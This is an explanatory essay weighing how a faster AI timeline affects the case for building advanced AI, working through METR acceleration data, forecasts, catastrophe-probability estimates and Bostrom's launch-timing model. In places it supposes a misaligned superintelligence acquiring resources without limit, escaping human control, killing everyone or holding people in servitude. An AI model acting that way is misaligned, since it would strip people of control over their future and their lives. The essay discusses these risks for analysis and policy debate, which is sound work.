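# Does a faster AI timeline change the case for building advanced AI?

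## What is being weighed, and three meanings of "faster"

Advanced AI means general artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses those experts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build advanced AI, and some of their leaders think they are close. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on the launch as the moment general AI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra had solved nearly all of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, but that the foundation does not accept a high score as proof that general AI has arrived.

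People hope for large benefits from advanced AI. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, but many people outside the companies hope for the same things. Stephen McAleese (2022) adds in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence that shared human aims could protect people against other dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and misused biotechnology.

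The fears are just as large. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. McAleese explains that loss of control could be fatal because a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources, and a superintelligence that acquired them without limit could make the Earth uninhabitable. The catastrophe probability, which many people call P(doom), is the chance that building advanced AI kills humanity or permanently removes its control over its future.

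Expected value combines the possible good and bad outcomes of a choice into one number by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI that goes well is worth +10 compared with never building it, and that a catastrophe is worth −100. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, the sum is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so building AI is better than not building it. At 18 percent, the sum is −9.8, so not building it is better. The sign changes at about 9 percent. People disagree about the inputs: how much worse extinction is than a disease left uncured, whether people who may never be born count, and how likely each outcome is.

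That sum compares building with never building, but most of the argument is about whether to build now or later. Amodei thinks that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits and that building too fast is reckless. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that one more year of safety work would cut the catastrophe probability from 5 percent to 4. The expected value rises from 4.5 to 5.6, so waiting is right as long as the benefits lost in that year are worth less than 1.1. A person can therefore consistently favour both building advanced AI and waiting. McAleese frames the choice in much the same way. He guesses that each year of safety research lowers the danger from AI by about one percentage point, in which case a year's delay makes sense if it raises all other dangers by less than that.

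### News, choice and a short takeoff

"AI is accelerating" can mean that people have learned advanced AI will arrive sooner than they expected, that someone is choosing to make it arrive sooner, or that going from very capable to superhuman AI will take little time. The example of buying a house shows why it matters which one a speaker means.

A couple has agreed to buy a house and is renting a flat until the sale goes through. The seller rings to say that they can have the keys in three weeks instead of three months. This news doesn't make the house any better or worse, but the couple now has only three weeks to get it surveyed and should ring a surveyor today. Alternatively, the couple could choose to pay the seller for an earlier date. That choice needs a reason, because although it saves rent, they may move in before anyone has looked at the wiring. It also matters how abrupt the handover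 is. If the boiler fails in the first week, that is a nuisance if they have kept the flat for another month, but if the lease ended the day they got the keys, they have nowhere to go back to.

An AI timeline is the date when people expect AI to reach a stated level of capability. When a timeline shortens, a good outcome is worth roughly what it was before, but there is less time for safety work, so the probability of catastrophe on arrival may well be higher. It doesn't follow that anyone should speed up, even if the capability is coming soon anyway. Arriving one year earlier removes a third of the remaining preparation time when three years are left, but only a thirtieth when thirty are left. Each month of speedup or delay therefore matters more when timelines are short, whichever is the better choice.

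The handover corresponds to the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI research work and AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. Its length can vary independently of the timeline. Automated research might arrive in 2045 and lead to superintelligence in four months, or arrive in 2028 and take five years to do so. A short takeoff leaves people little time to notice and correct a mistake, but it can also reduce some risks. McAleese explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between state hazards and step hazards. The risk from a state hazard, such as nuclear war, builds up with every month spent in a vulnerable condition. The risk from a step hazard comes from the advance itself, however long the advance takes. A short takeoff therefore reduces the risk if the danger lies in living alongside half-controlled systems, but only takes away time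 to prepare if the danger lies in each new jump in ability.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely shared measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at three and a half minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of that speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's older set gives a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

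Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, slower than January's figure of 89 but much faster than the long-run 196. The task sets differ, so these figures don't establish a slowdown, but they don't indicate runaway progress either. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

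The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, properly accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

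METR staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found Anthropic's models had been improving on its capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

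This figure is uncertain for several reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make an equally faster company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics,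 where a computer can check the answer.

OpenAI has been more open with its numbers. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that do multi-step work unaided, completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. These rates cover only the tasks that staff give the agents, so they don't measure AI's share of all research, and staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. OpenAI's overall speedup looks modest next to Anthropic's. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a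 year since late 2024.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more sceptical lesson from OpenAI's data. At a required success rate of 80 percent, the length of task that AI can complete falls to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and to about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark extrapolations for the same reliability are more than thirty times higher. OpenAI's figures and Naam's are compatible, because an agent that completes nearly half of the three-hour jobs can greatly help a researcher who checks its work and still be a poor replacement for that researcher.

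So far nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI designs its own successor without human help, and the successor does the same. Amodei uses the term more loosely and writes that it is starting to happen across the industry. Showing a self-sustaining loop would require a growth rate that keeps rising because of AI's own work. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rates before and after a single date, so we can't use it to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of a continuing rise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, takes METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default quicken further. His reply is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no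 strong evidence of a bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident about this.

### When forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the automated coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 early in 2026.

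In August the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation that gives dates like these. Kokotajlo guesses that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about 21 months and ends in spring 2028. The group's corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys gives a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five, which moves the date to late 2027. These inputs rely on self-reports much like those that METR discounts.

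The group's forecasts vary more than its reputation suggests. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He thinks the takeoff after that could last anywhere from under six months to more than five years. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they estimate what is possible at full speed and don't settle what speed to choose.

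Other forecasts differ even more. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam thinks real work inside the laboratories is improving far too slowly for such dates. When McAleese collected forecasts in 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of general AI by 2041. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had just moved her median for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution from 2050 to 2040. The forecasts differ partly because people have learned more since then, and partly because they refer to different milestones. A system that can replace programmers may not be able to replace doctors or judges.

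### How likely a catastrophe is

Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe the way METR measures a time horizon, because the event has never happened, so every published figure is a judgment. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, experts on average gave an 18 percent chance that AI able to do most human professions would cause an existential catastrophe. In a later survey, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 10 percent over this century. With the invented values of +10 and −100, a 5 percent chance favours building, while a 10 or 18 percent chance counts against it.

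These figures are old and measure different things. The survey average is conditional on the AI existing, while Ord's 10 percent covers a whole century and includes the possibility that nobody builds it. More recent warnings often come without a number. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that, after METR's findings on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two views are compatible because Lifland is worried about systems that do not exist yet.

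McAleese's estimate of the risk depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. He would have put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent if it had appeared in 2022, and perhaps at 90 percent or more with no safety work at all. Ord's 10 percent already assumes that people will put serious effort into making AI safe before it arrives. Much of the gap between 10 and 50 percent therefore reflects different assumptions about how much of that work gets done in time.

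## A simple model of launching now or later

Waiting gives safety work more time, but people lose some of the benefits in the meantime. Some patients die before a cure arrives, and a war or pandemic could destroy civilisation before it benefits. Binder built a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the model's result in a footnote, which says that it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. McAleese compares the same two quantities without algebra.

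### Deriving the rule

The background hazard, m, is the yearly chance of losing the benefits of AI for some other reason while waiting. If m stays constant, the chance that those benefits are still available after t years is e^(−mt). With a hazard of 1 percent, that chance is 99 percent after one year and about 90 percent after ten.

Suppose safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, at a constant proportional rate s, the rate of safety progress, so that p(t) = p(0) × e^(−st). If s is 10 percent a year, a probability of 20 percent falls to 18.1 percent after one year and 12.1 percent after five. The improvement gets smaller each year, as one would expect if researchers solve the easier problems first.

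A good outcome requires getting through the wait and then launching without a catastrophe, so its probability is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

The left-hand factor shrinks with time and the right-hand one grows. To find out whether a little more waiting helps, compare what it gains with what it costs. Safety work removes s × p from the catastrophe probability per year. The background hazard takes away m × (1 − p) per year. The factor 1 − p is there because waiting only destroys something of value if the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as

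s × p > m × (1 − p), which is the same as p > m/(m + s).

So the rule is to wait until the catastrophe probability has fallen to m/(m + s), and to launch immediately if it is already lower. Setting the derivative of the probability of a good outcome to zero gives the same answer. Only the ratio of m to s affects the threshold. The threshold is 10 percent if safety improves nine times as fast as the background hazard accumulates, and 50 percent if the two rates are equal.

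### The same facts, three answers

The results that follow come from no published source. They are plain arithmetic on assumed inputs.

Suppose the probability that launching advanced AI causes a catastrophe is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. Launching now then gives an 80 percent chance of a good outcome, whatever the background hazard. How long to wait depends on what a person thinks would be lost by waiting.

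One person wants to live to see the benefits. Bostrom uses 40 years as a round figure for the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today, which corresponds to a constant hazard of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The threshold is 2.5/12.5, or exactly 20 percent, so this person should launch now. A second person counts the deaths that AI might have prevented. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of 8.2 billion people. The threshold drops to about 7 percent, which takes about ten years to reach. A third person cares only about whether humanity survives, and guesses that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it in any year. For that person the threshold is 1 percent and the wait is about 30 years.

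| What the delay costs | Background hazard per year | Launch when p falls to | Wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own death, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |
| Deaths among everyone alive | 0.76% | 7% | 10 years | 86% |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |

These three people agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is getting safer, so arguing about P(doom) would not resolve any disagreement between them.

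The two hazards based on ordinary mortality give answers ten years apart because neither describes real mortality very well. At a constant hazard of 2.5 percent, about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the actual number. At a constant 0.76 percent, the average person would live another 130 years. The world's population is fairly young, so the death rate among people now alive starts low and climbs as they age. The rule depends on the hazard around the time of launch. For people alive today, the better answer on these inputs is therefore probably to wait a little under ten years rather than launch now.

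The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. With a background hazard of 0.76 percent and the same starting point of 20 percent, the best wait is zero if safety improves by 3 percent a year, ten years if it improves by 10 percent, and five years if it improves by 50 percent. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller tables.

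### What the model leaves out

The model gives no value to life before launch, so thirty good years without a launch score zero. If safety work achieves nothing, s is zero and the threshold is m/m, or 100 percent. The best choice in the model is then to launch immediately, even if catastrophe is almost certain. Few people would accept that, because they would rather have the years they can count on.

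It also has no danger after a successful launch and no discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits that come later. It is easy to add all three. Suppose that a year of life is worth the same before and after launch, that a yearly hazard n remains after a launch that goes well, and that people discount the future at a rate r. Maximising the expected discounted years of life then gives a threshold of

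(m − n)/(m + s + r).

Each addition lowers the threshold and so favours a longer wait. Bostrom estimates that AI-assisted medicine could extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years, which makes n about 0.07 percent. For the person with 40 years left, who was exactly at the threshold, this lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 19.4 percent, and the best wait becomes about three months. Adding a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold to about 16 percent and lengthens the wait to nearly two and a half years. The correction matters more to the person who worries about extinction. If advanced AI only halved the other dangers instead of ending them, that person's best wait would grow from 30 years to 37.

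Bostrom points out that discounting, which otherwise favours delay, can favour launching sooner if life after launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the improvement.

The model's other weakness is that it assumes constant rates. Safety research could stall for two years and then produce a breakthrough. Because the rule compares only current gains and losses, it would recommend launching during the stall, even though someone who foresaw the breakthrough should wait for it. The background hazard can also change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a prominent view that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which it will be either secure or extinct. On that view, the hazard is high now and low later, so a constant rate cannot represent it.

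### How large the other dangers are

McAleese's paper helps check whether 0.1 percent a year is a sensible figure for the extinction risk from everything except AI. He takes his estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. McAleese calculates that these state hazards add up to roughly 0.003 percent a year.

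The one percentage point that McAleese expects from a year of safety research is about 300 times as large. If state hazards were the only danger while waiting, he thinks people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

Ord estimates that new technologies other than AI are far more dangerous. He gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-caused dangers another 1 in 30, and the remaining human-caused dangers 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 8 percent is a little under 0.1 percent a year.

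But these dangers won't be spread evenly over time, because they are step hazards, which arrive with particular inventions. The background hazard could be tiny for fifteen years and then jump when somebody works out how to make a lethal virus cheaply. McAleese's best argument for building superintelligence early is that an aligned superintelligence, if it came first, could guide humanity past the other inventions. People would then face only the danger from AI, instead of several other dangers and then AI as well. But he objects that hurrying uses up the time needed to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow down the other dangerous technologies, so that AI can still come first without being rushed.

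McAleese expects AI risk to fall in a straight line, from 50 percent in 2022 to almost nothing after 50 years of work. This makes the choice of background hazard even more important. With an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting the full 50 years gives a 95 percent chance of a good outcome. Someone with an annual hazard of 2.5 percent would gain one percentage point from a year's delay but lose 1.25, so that person should launch today and accept even odds of catastrophe. Waiting 50 years would leave them only a 29 percent chance of seeing a good outcome. These results depend on a guess that AI risk falls by one point a year, which McAleese calls very uncertain. His comparison with state hazards would still hold if that guess were wrong by a factor of ten, but a comparison with a person's own mortality would not.

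### If the technology arrives five years sooner

In the earlier example, the technology becomes available when the catastrophe probability is 20 percent. If it instead becomes available five years earlier, and safety improves with calendar time, researchers have had five fewer years to work and the catastrophe probability on arrival is about 33 percent.

If the technology arrives five years earlier, the best launch date stays the same. The threshold depends on m and s, which the arrival date does not change, so the catastrophe probability still takes until the same calendar year to fall far enough. The finished technology goes unused for five more years. The person with 40 years left should pause for five years instead of launching on arrival, the person counting deaths for about 15 instead of ten, and the person worried about extinction for 35 instead of 30. Their chances of a good outcome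 are the same as on the slower schedule.

Suppose instead that nobody can pause, and launch follows as soon as the technology exists. The early launch has a 67 percent chance of going well. The later launch has an 80 percent chance, but people must first survive five more years of background hazard. Measured from the earlier date, the chance of a good outcome on the slower schedule is therefore 71 percent with an annual hazard of 2.5 percent, 77 percent with a hazard of 0.76 percent and 80 percent with a hazard of 0.1 percent. All three people lose from the faster schedule, but the loss ranges from less than four percentage points for the one with 40 years left to nearly 13 for the one worried about extinction. Someone who cared only about their own survival would prefer the faster schedule if they had less than about 28 years to live.

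Earlier arrival can also be a gain. Suppose the catastrophe probability would have been only 10 percent when the technology arrived on the original schedule. For the person with 40 years left, the best launch date would then have been about seven years earlier, before the technology was ready. Getting it five years sooner raises their chance of a good outcome from 79 percent to 84 percent. Faster progress helps if AI would otherwise arrive after the best launch date, but current estimates of the danger vary too much to settle whether it would.

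If some waiting was already right, a faster timeline changes the calculation only when another of the model's assumptions also fails. The clearest case, described above, is that pausing becomes impossible.

Another possibility is that safety progress depends on AI capability rather than elapsed time. Researchers may be unable to learn much about controlling a powerful system until they have something close to it to study. McAleese partly agrees. He expects safety work to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the right kind of system. In the extreme case, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent when the technology arrives, regardless of the date. The early launch then has an 80 percent chance of success instead of 67, nobody benefits from the technology arriving later, and the best launch date is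 the full five years earlier.

Waiting can also become more dangerous once the technology exists, because thieves may copy it or a less careful rival may build its own. Suppose this raises the background hazard from 0.1 to 2 percent a year for the person worried about extinction. Their threshold rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent, and the best pause shrinks from 35 years to about seven. This person should launch much sooner, even though AI is no safer and the chance of a good outcome has fallen from 96 percent to 73 percent.

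### The price of a year

The timing rule needs a forecast of how quickly safety will improve. People can also ask how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to have advanced AI a year earlier. The break-even risk is the amount at which launching earlier is neither better nor worse. If launching a year from now carries a catastrophe probability p, the chance of survival is about (1 − m) × (1 − p). If launching today adds an extra risk x, the chance is 1 − p − x. These are equal when x is about m × (1 − p), which is the break-even risk.

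With a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, the break-even risk is 2 percentage points for the person with 40 years left, 0.6 for the person counting deaths and 0.08 for the person worried about extinction. In the worked example, a year of safety work removes about 2 points, so the person with 40 years left had no reason to wait and the other two did. The break-even risk shrinks as the probability of catastrophe rises, because a year's delay gives up less when the launch is less likely to go well.

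KatjaGrace (2025) argued in *Winning the power to lose* that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Several commenters said what they would trade for a year, and their answers differed enormously.

Logan Riggs argued that delaying AI by a year is worth it only if this lowers P(doom) by at least 1 percentage point, because about 1 percent of the world's people die each year. His figure is slightly too high. With his 10 percent chance of doom and the actual death rate of 0.76 percent, the break-even reduction is about 0.7 points. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, also thought the common-sense threshold was closer to 1 percent than to 0.1 percent.

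The commenter ryan_greenblatt gave the 0.1 percent figure as his overall judgment and his guess at what common sense implies. It is close to the 0.08 points in the worked example, but he reached it differently. He assumed that the United States was already delaying AI to make it safe, and estimated a roughly 1 percent chance each year of a shock that could leave AI in the hands of a worse government. If there were no such shocks and human deaths were the only harm from delay, he would accept a risk of just 0.002 percent. Another commenter, habryka, doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that society's real limit was nearer 0.01 percent.

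The highest of these break-even risks is 500 times the lowest. In the worked example, the wait is about six years at a break-even risk of 1 percent, about 28 years at 0.1 percent, and about 67 years at 0.002 percent. Nobody can forecast safety research 67 years ahead, so in practice a break-even risk of 0.002 percent means waiting for as long as the research is still making any progress.

Part of the spread comes from different ideas about what could go wrong during a delay, but much of it comes from different moral views. MichaelDickens objected that Riggs's 1 percent makes sense only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would drastically lower the figure. Riggs had already noted that the figure is also lower for someone who cares mostly about their own young children. They would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by 0.1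 percent, or perhaps only 0.02 percent, because young children are very unlikely to die in the meantime.

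## The case for speed on behalf of people alive now

Riggs's 1 percent suits someone who holds what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only people already alive. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout and works out when people who hold it should want to launch.

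Bostrom starts from the fact that people are not safe without superintelligence either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argue for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, most of them within a few decades. He compares developing AI to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette other writers have used. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps several months left and a small chance of dying on any given day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, it adds many healthier years. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though the patient could die during the wait.

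### Now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. It uses the same two life expectancies as before, about 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The second assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

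(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent.

At a risk of exactly 97 percent, people would have a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. That averages out to 42 years, two more than they have left now, even though everyone would almost certainly die on the day of the launch. The threshold also depends on how much longer people would live if they survived. Bostrom calculates that if AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

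In this calculation, x is the probability of extinction, a narrower outcome than the catastrophe in earlier sections. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than 97 percent, and plausibly as high as 100. But death is the worst outcome in his model. Some readers objected that a near miss could leave people in permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. If servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, and every failure led to it, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 49 percent.

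### When waiting makes AI safer

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. This gives the timing rule from the previous section, with a small hazard added after launch. The table shows the results if the probability of catastrophe starts at 50 percent. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the right-hand column is calculated from his formula.

| Yearly fall in the catastrophe probability | Best wait | Probability at launch |
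|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

As in the simple model, the waits are short at both ends of the table. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the first year of safety work removes half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points that a person with 40 years left loses by waiting a year at even odds. When the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the first year removes 45 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile, but after less than two years hardly any risk is left to remove.

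The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent, which looks like a misprint, since his formula gives about 31.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

People care about more than their total number of years, so Bostrom adds some common preferences one at a time. He starts with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With the figure he takes from health economics, doubling the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life makes it about 1.7 times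 as valuable.

Each row in the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits come from Bostrom's tables. The highest acceptable risks in the last three rows follow from his formulas, though he doesn't print them.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
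|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lowers the break-even risk of catastrophe from 97 percent to 44 percent, with no other change in assumptions. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is therefore worth less than twice the current one, instead of 35 times as much.

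A better life after launch makes the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should not launch while the risk is above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A short wait improves the odds of reaching that life, and those odds matter more the better it would be.

Bostrom concludes that these additions shift the best date without overturning his basic result. That is fair if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, since the best wait then stays between about seven and 11 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice moves from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again, depending on a discount rate and a guess about how pleasant life will be. Even in the most cautious case, which adds only the discount rate, someone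 who starts at 50 percent and sees the risk fall by 10 percent a year should take the large gamble of launching when it reaches about 15 percent.

### Age, illness and poverty

All these results are for a person with 40 years left, and Bostrom stresses that the best date is not the same for everyone. Suppose that only length of life matters, and that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. His formula then gives a best wait of 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left, as before, but only about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

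People who are ill, like the old, have a reason to prefer an early launch. So do people who are poor or miserable, because they give up less if it fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom thinks this holds for people in poor countries even though they are younger on average, which might make them more patient. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and even after allowing for age, people in poor countries have fewer years left.

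Concern for relatives probably makes little difference overall, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

Prioritarianism, a principle behind some approaches to public policy, gives extra weight to benefits for the people who are worst off. If the old, the ill and the poor gain most from an early launch, this principle makes the best launch date earlier, though Bostrom gives no figures for how much. He also admits that the result depends on how one decides who is badly off. If people with few years left are badly off, the old deserve extra weight and the best date is earlier. Others think a life is complete at about seventy, so further years add little. On that view, the young could lose most from a failed launch, and the best date would be significantly later.

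Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at seventy. He thinks people find very old age unattractive because it now brings illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weak evidence about whether somebody's 700th year would be worth as much as their 30th.

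The argument from priority for the poor also assumes that the poor would get the treatments. Bostrom's calculations give everyone the longer life, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. Suppose a person has only a one in ten chance of getting the treatments, and life otherwise goes on as before if the launch succeeds. Counting only length of life, with a 3 percent discount rate, the highest risk that person should accept drops from 44 percent to 7 percent. The people with the most to gain from superintelligence may therefore have little reason to accept the risk unless they can trust others to share the results.

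### Arriving early and then pausing

Bostrom thinks the steady decline in catastrophe probability assumed so far is unrealistic. Like McAleese, he expects safety work to become more useful as researchers get closer to building advanced AI. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

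In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after advanced AI becomes available. It then falls by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent in the first 3.6 months and to 26 percent a year later. One of the rates he assumes for research before the system exists is 5 percent a year, and at that rate the fall from 50 to 35 percent would take about seven years.

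This gives people a reason to reach the capability sooner even if they don't want to launch immediately. In one scenario, advanced AI is ten years away, the risk is 50 percent today, and safety work before arrival lowers it by 5 percent a year. The table compares several plans for a person with 40 years left by the simple measure from the previous section, which is the chance of living until the launch and then surviving it. The figures are calculated from Bostrom's inputs.

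| Advanced AI available | Pause before launch | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | None | 30% | 55% |
| In ten years | 1.3 years | 16% | 64% |
| Today | None | 50% | 50% |
| Today | 3.6 months | 35% | 65% |
| Today | 1.3 years | 26% | 72% |

The best plan in the table is to get the system immediately and study it for 1.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model, which includes discounting, better lives and diminishing value, produces the same result for this scenario. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Nobody can obtain advanced AI today, but the comparison shows why someone with a person-affecting view might welcome a shorter timeline.

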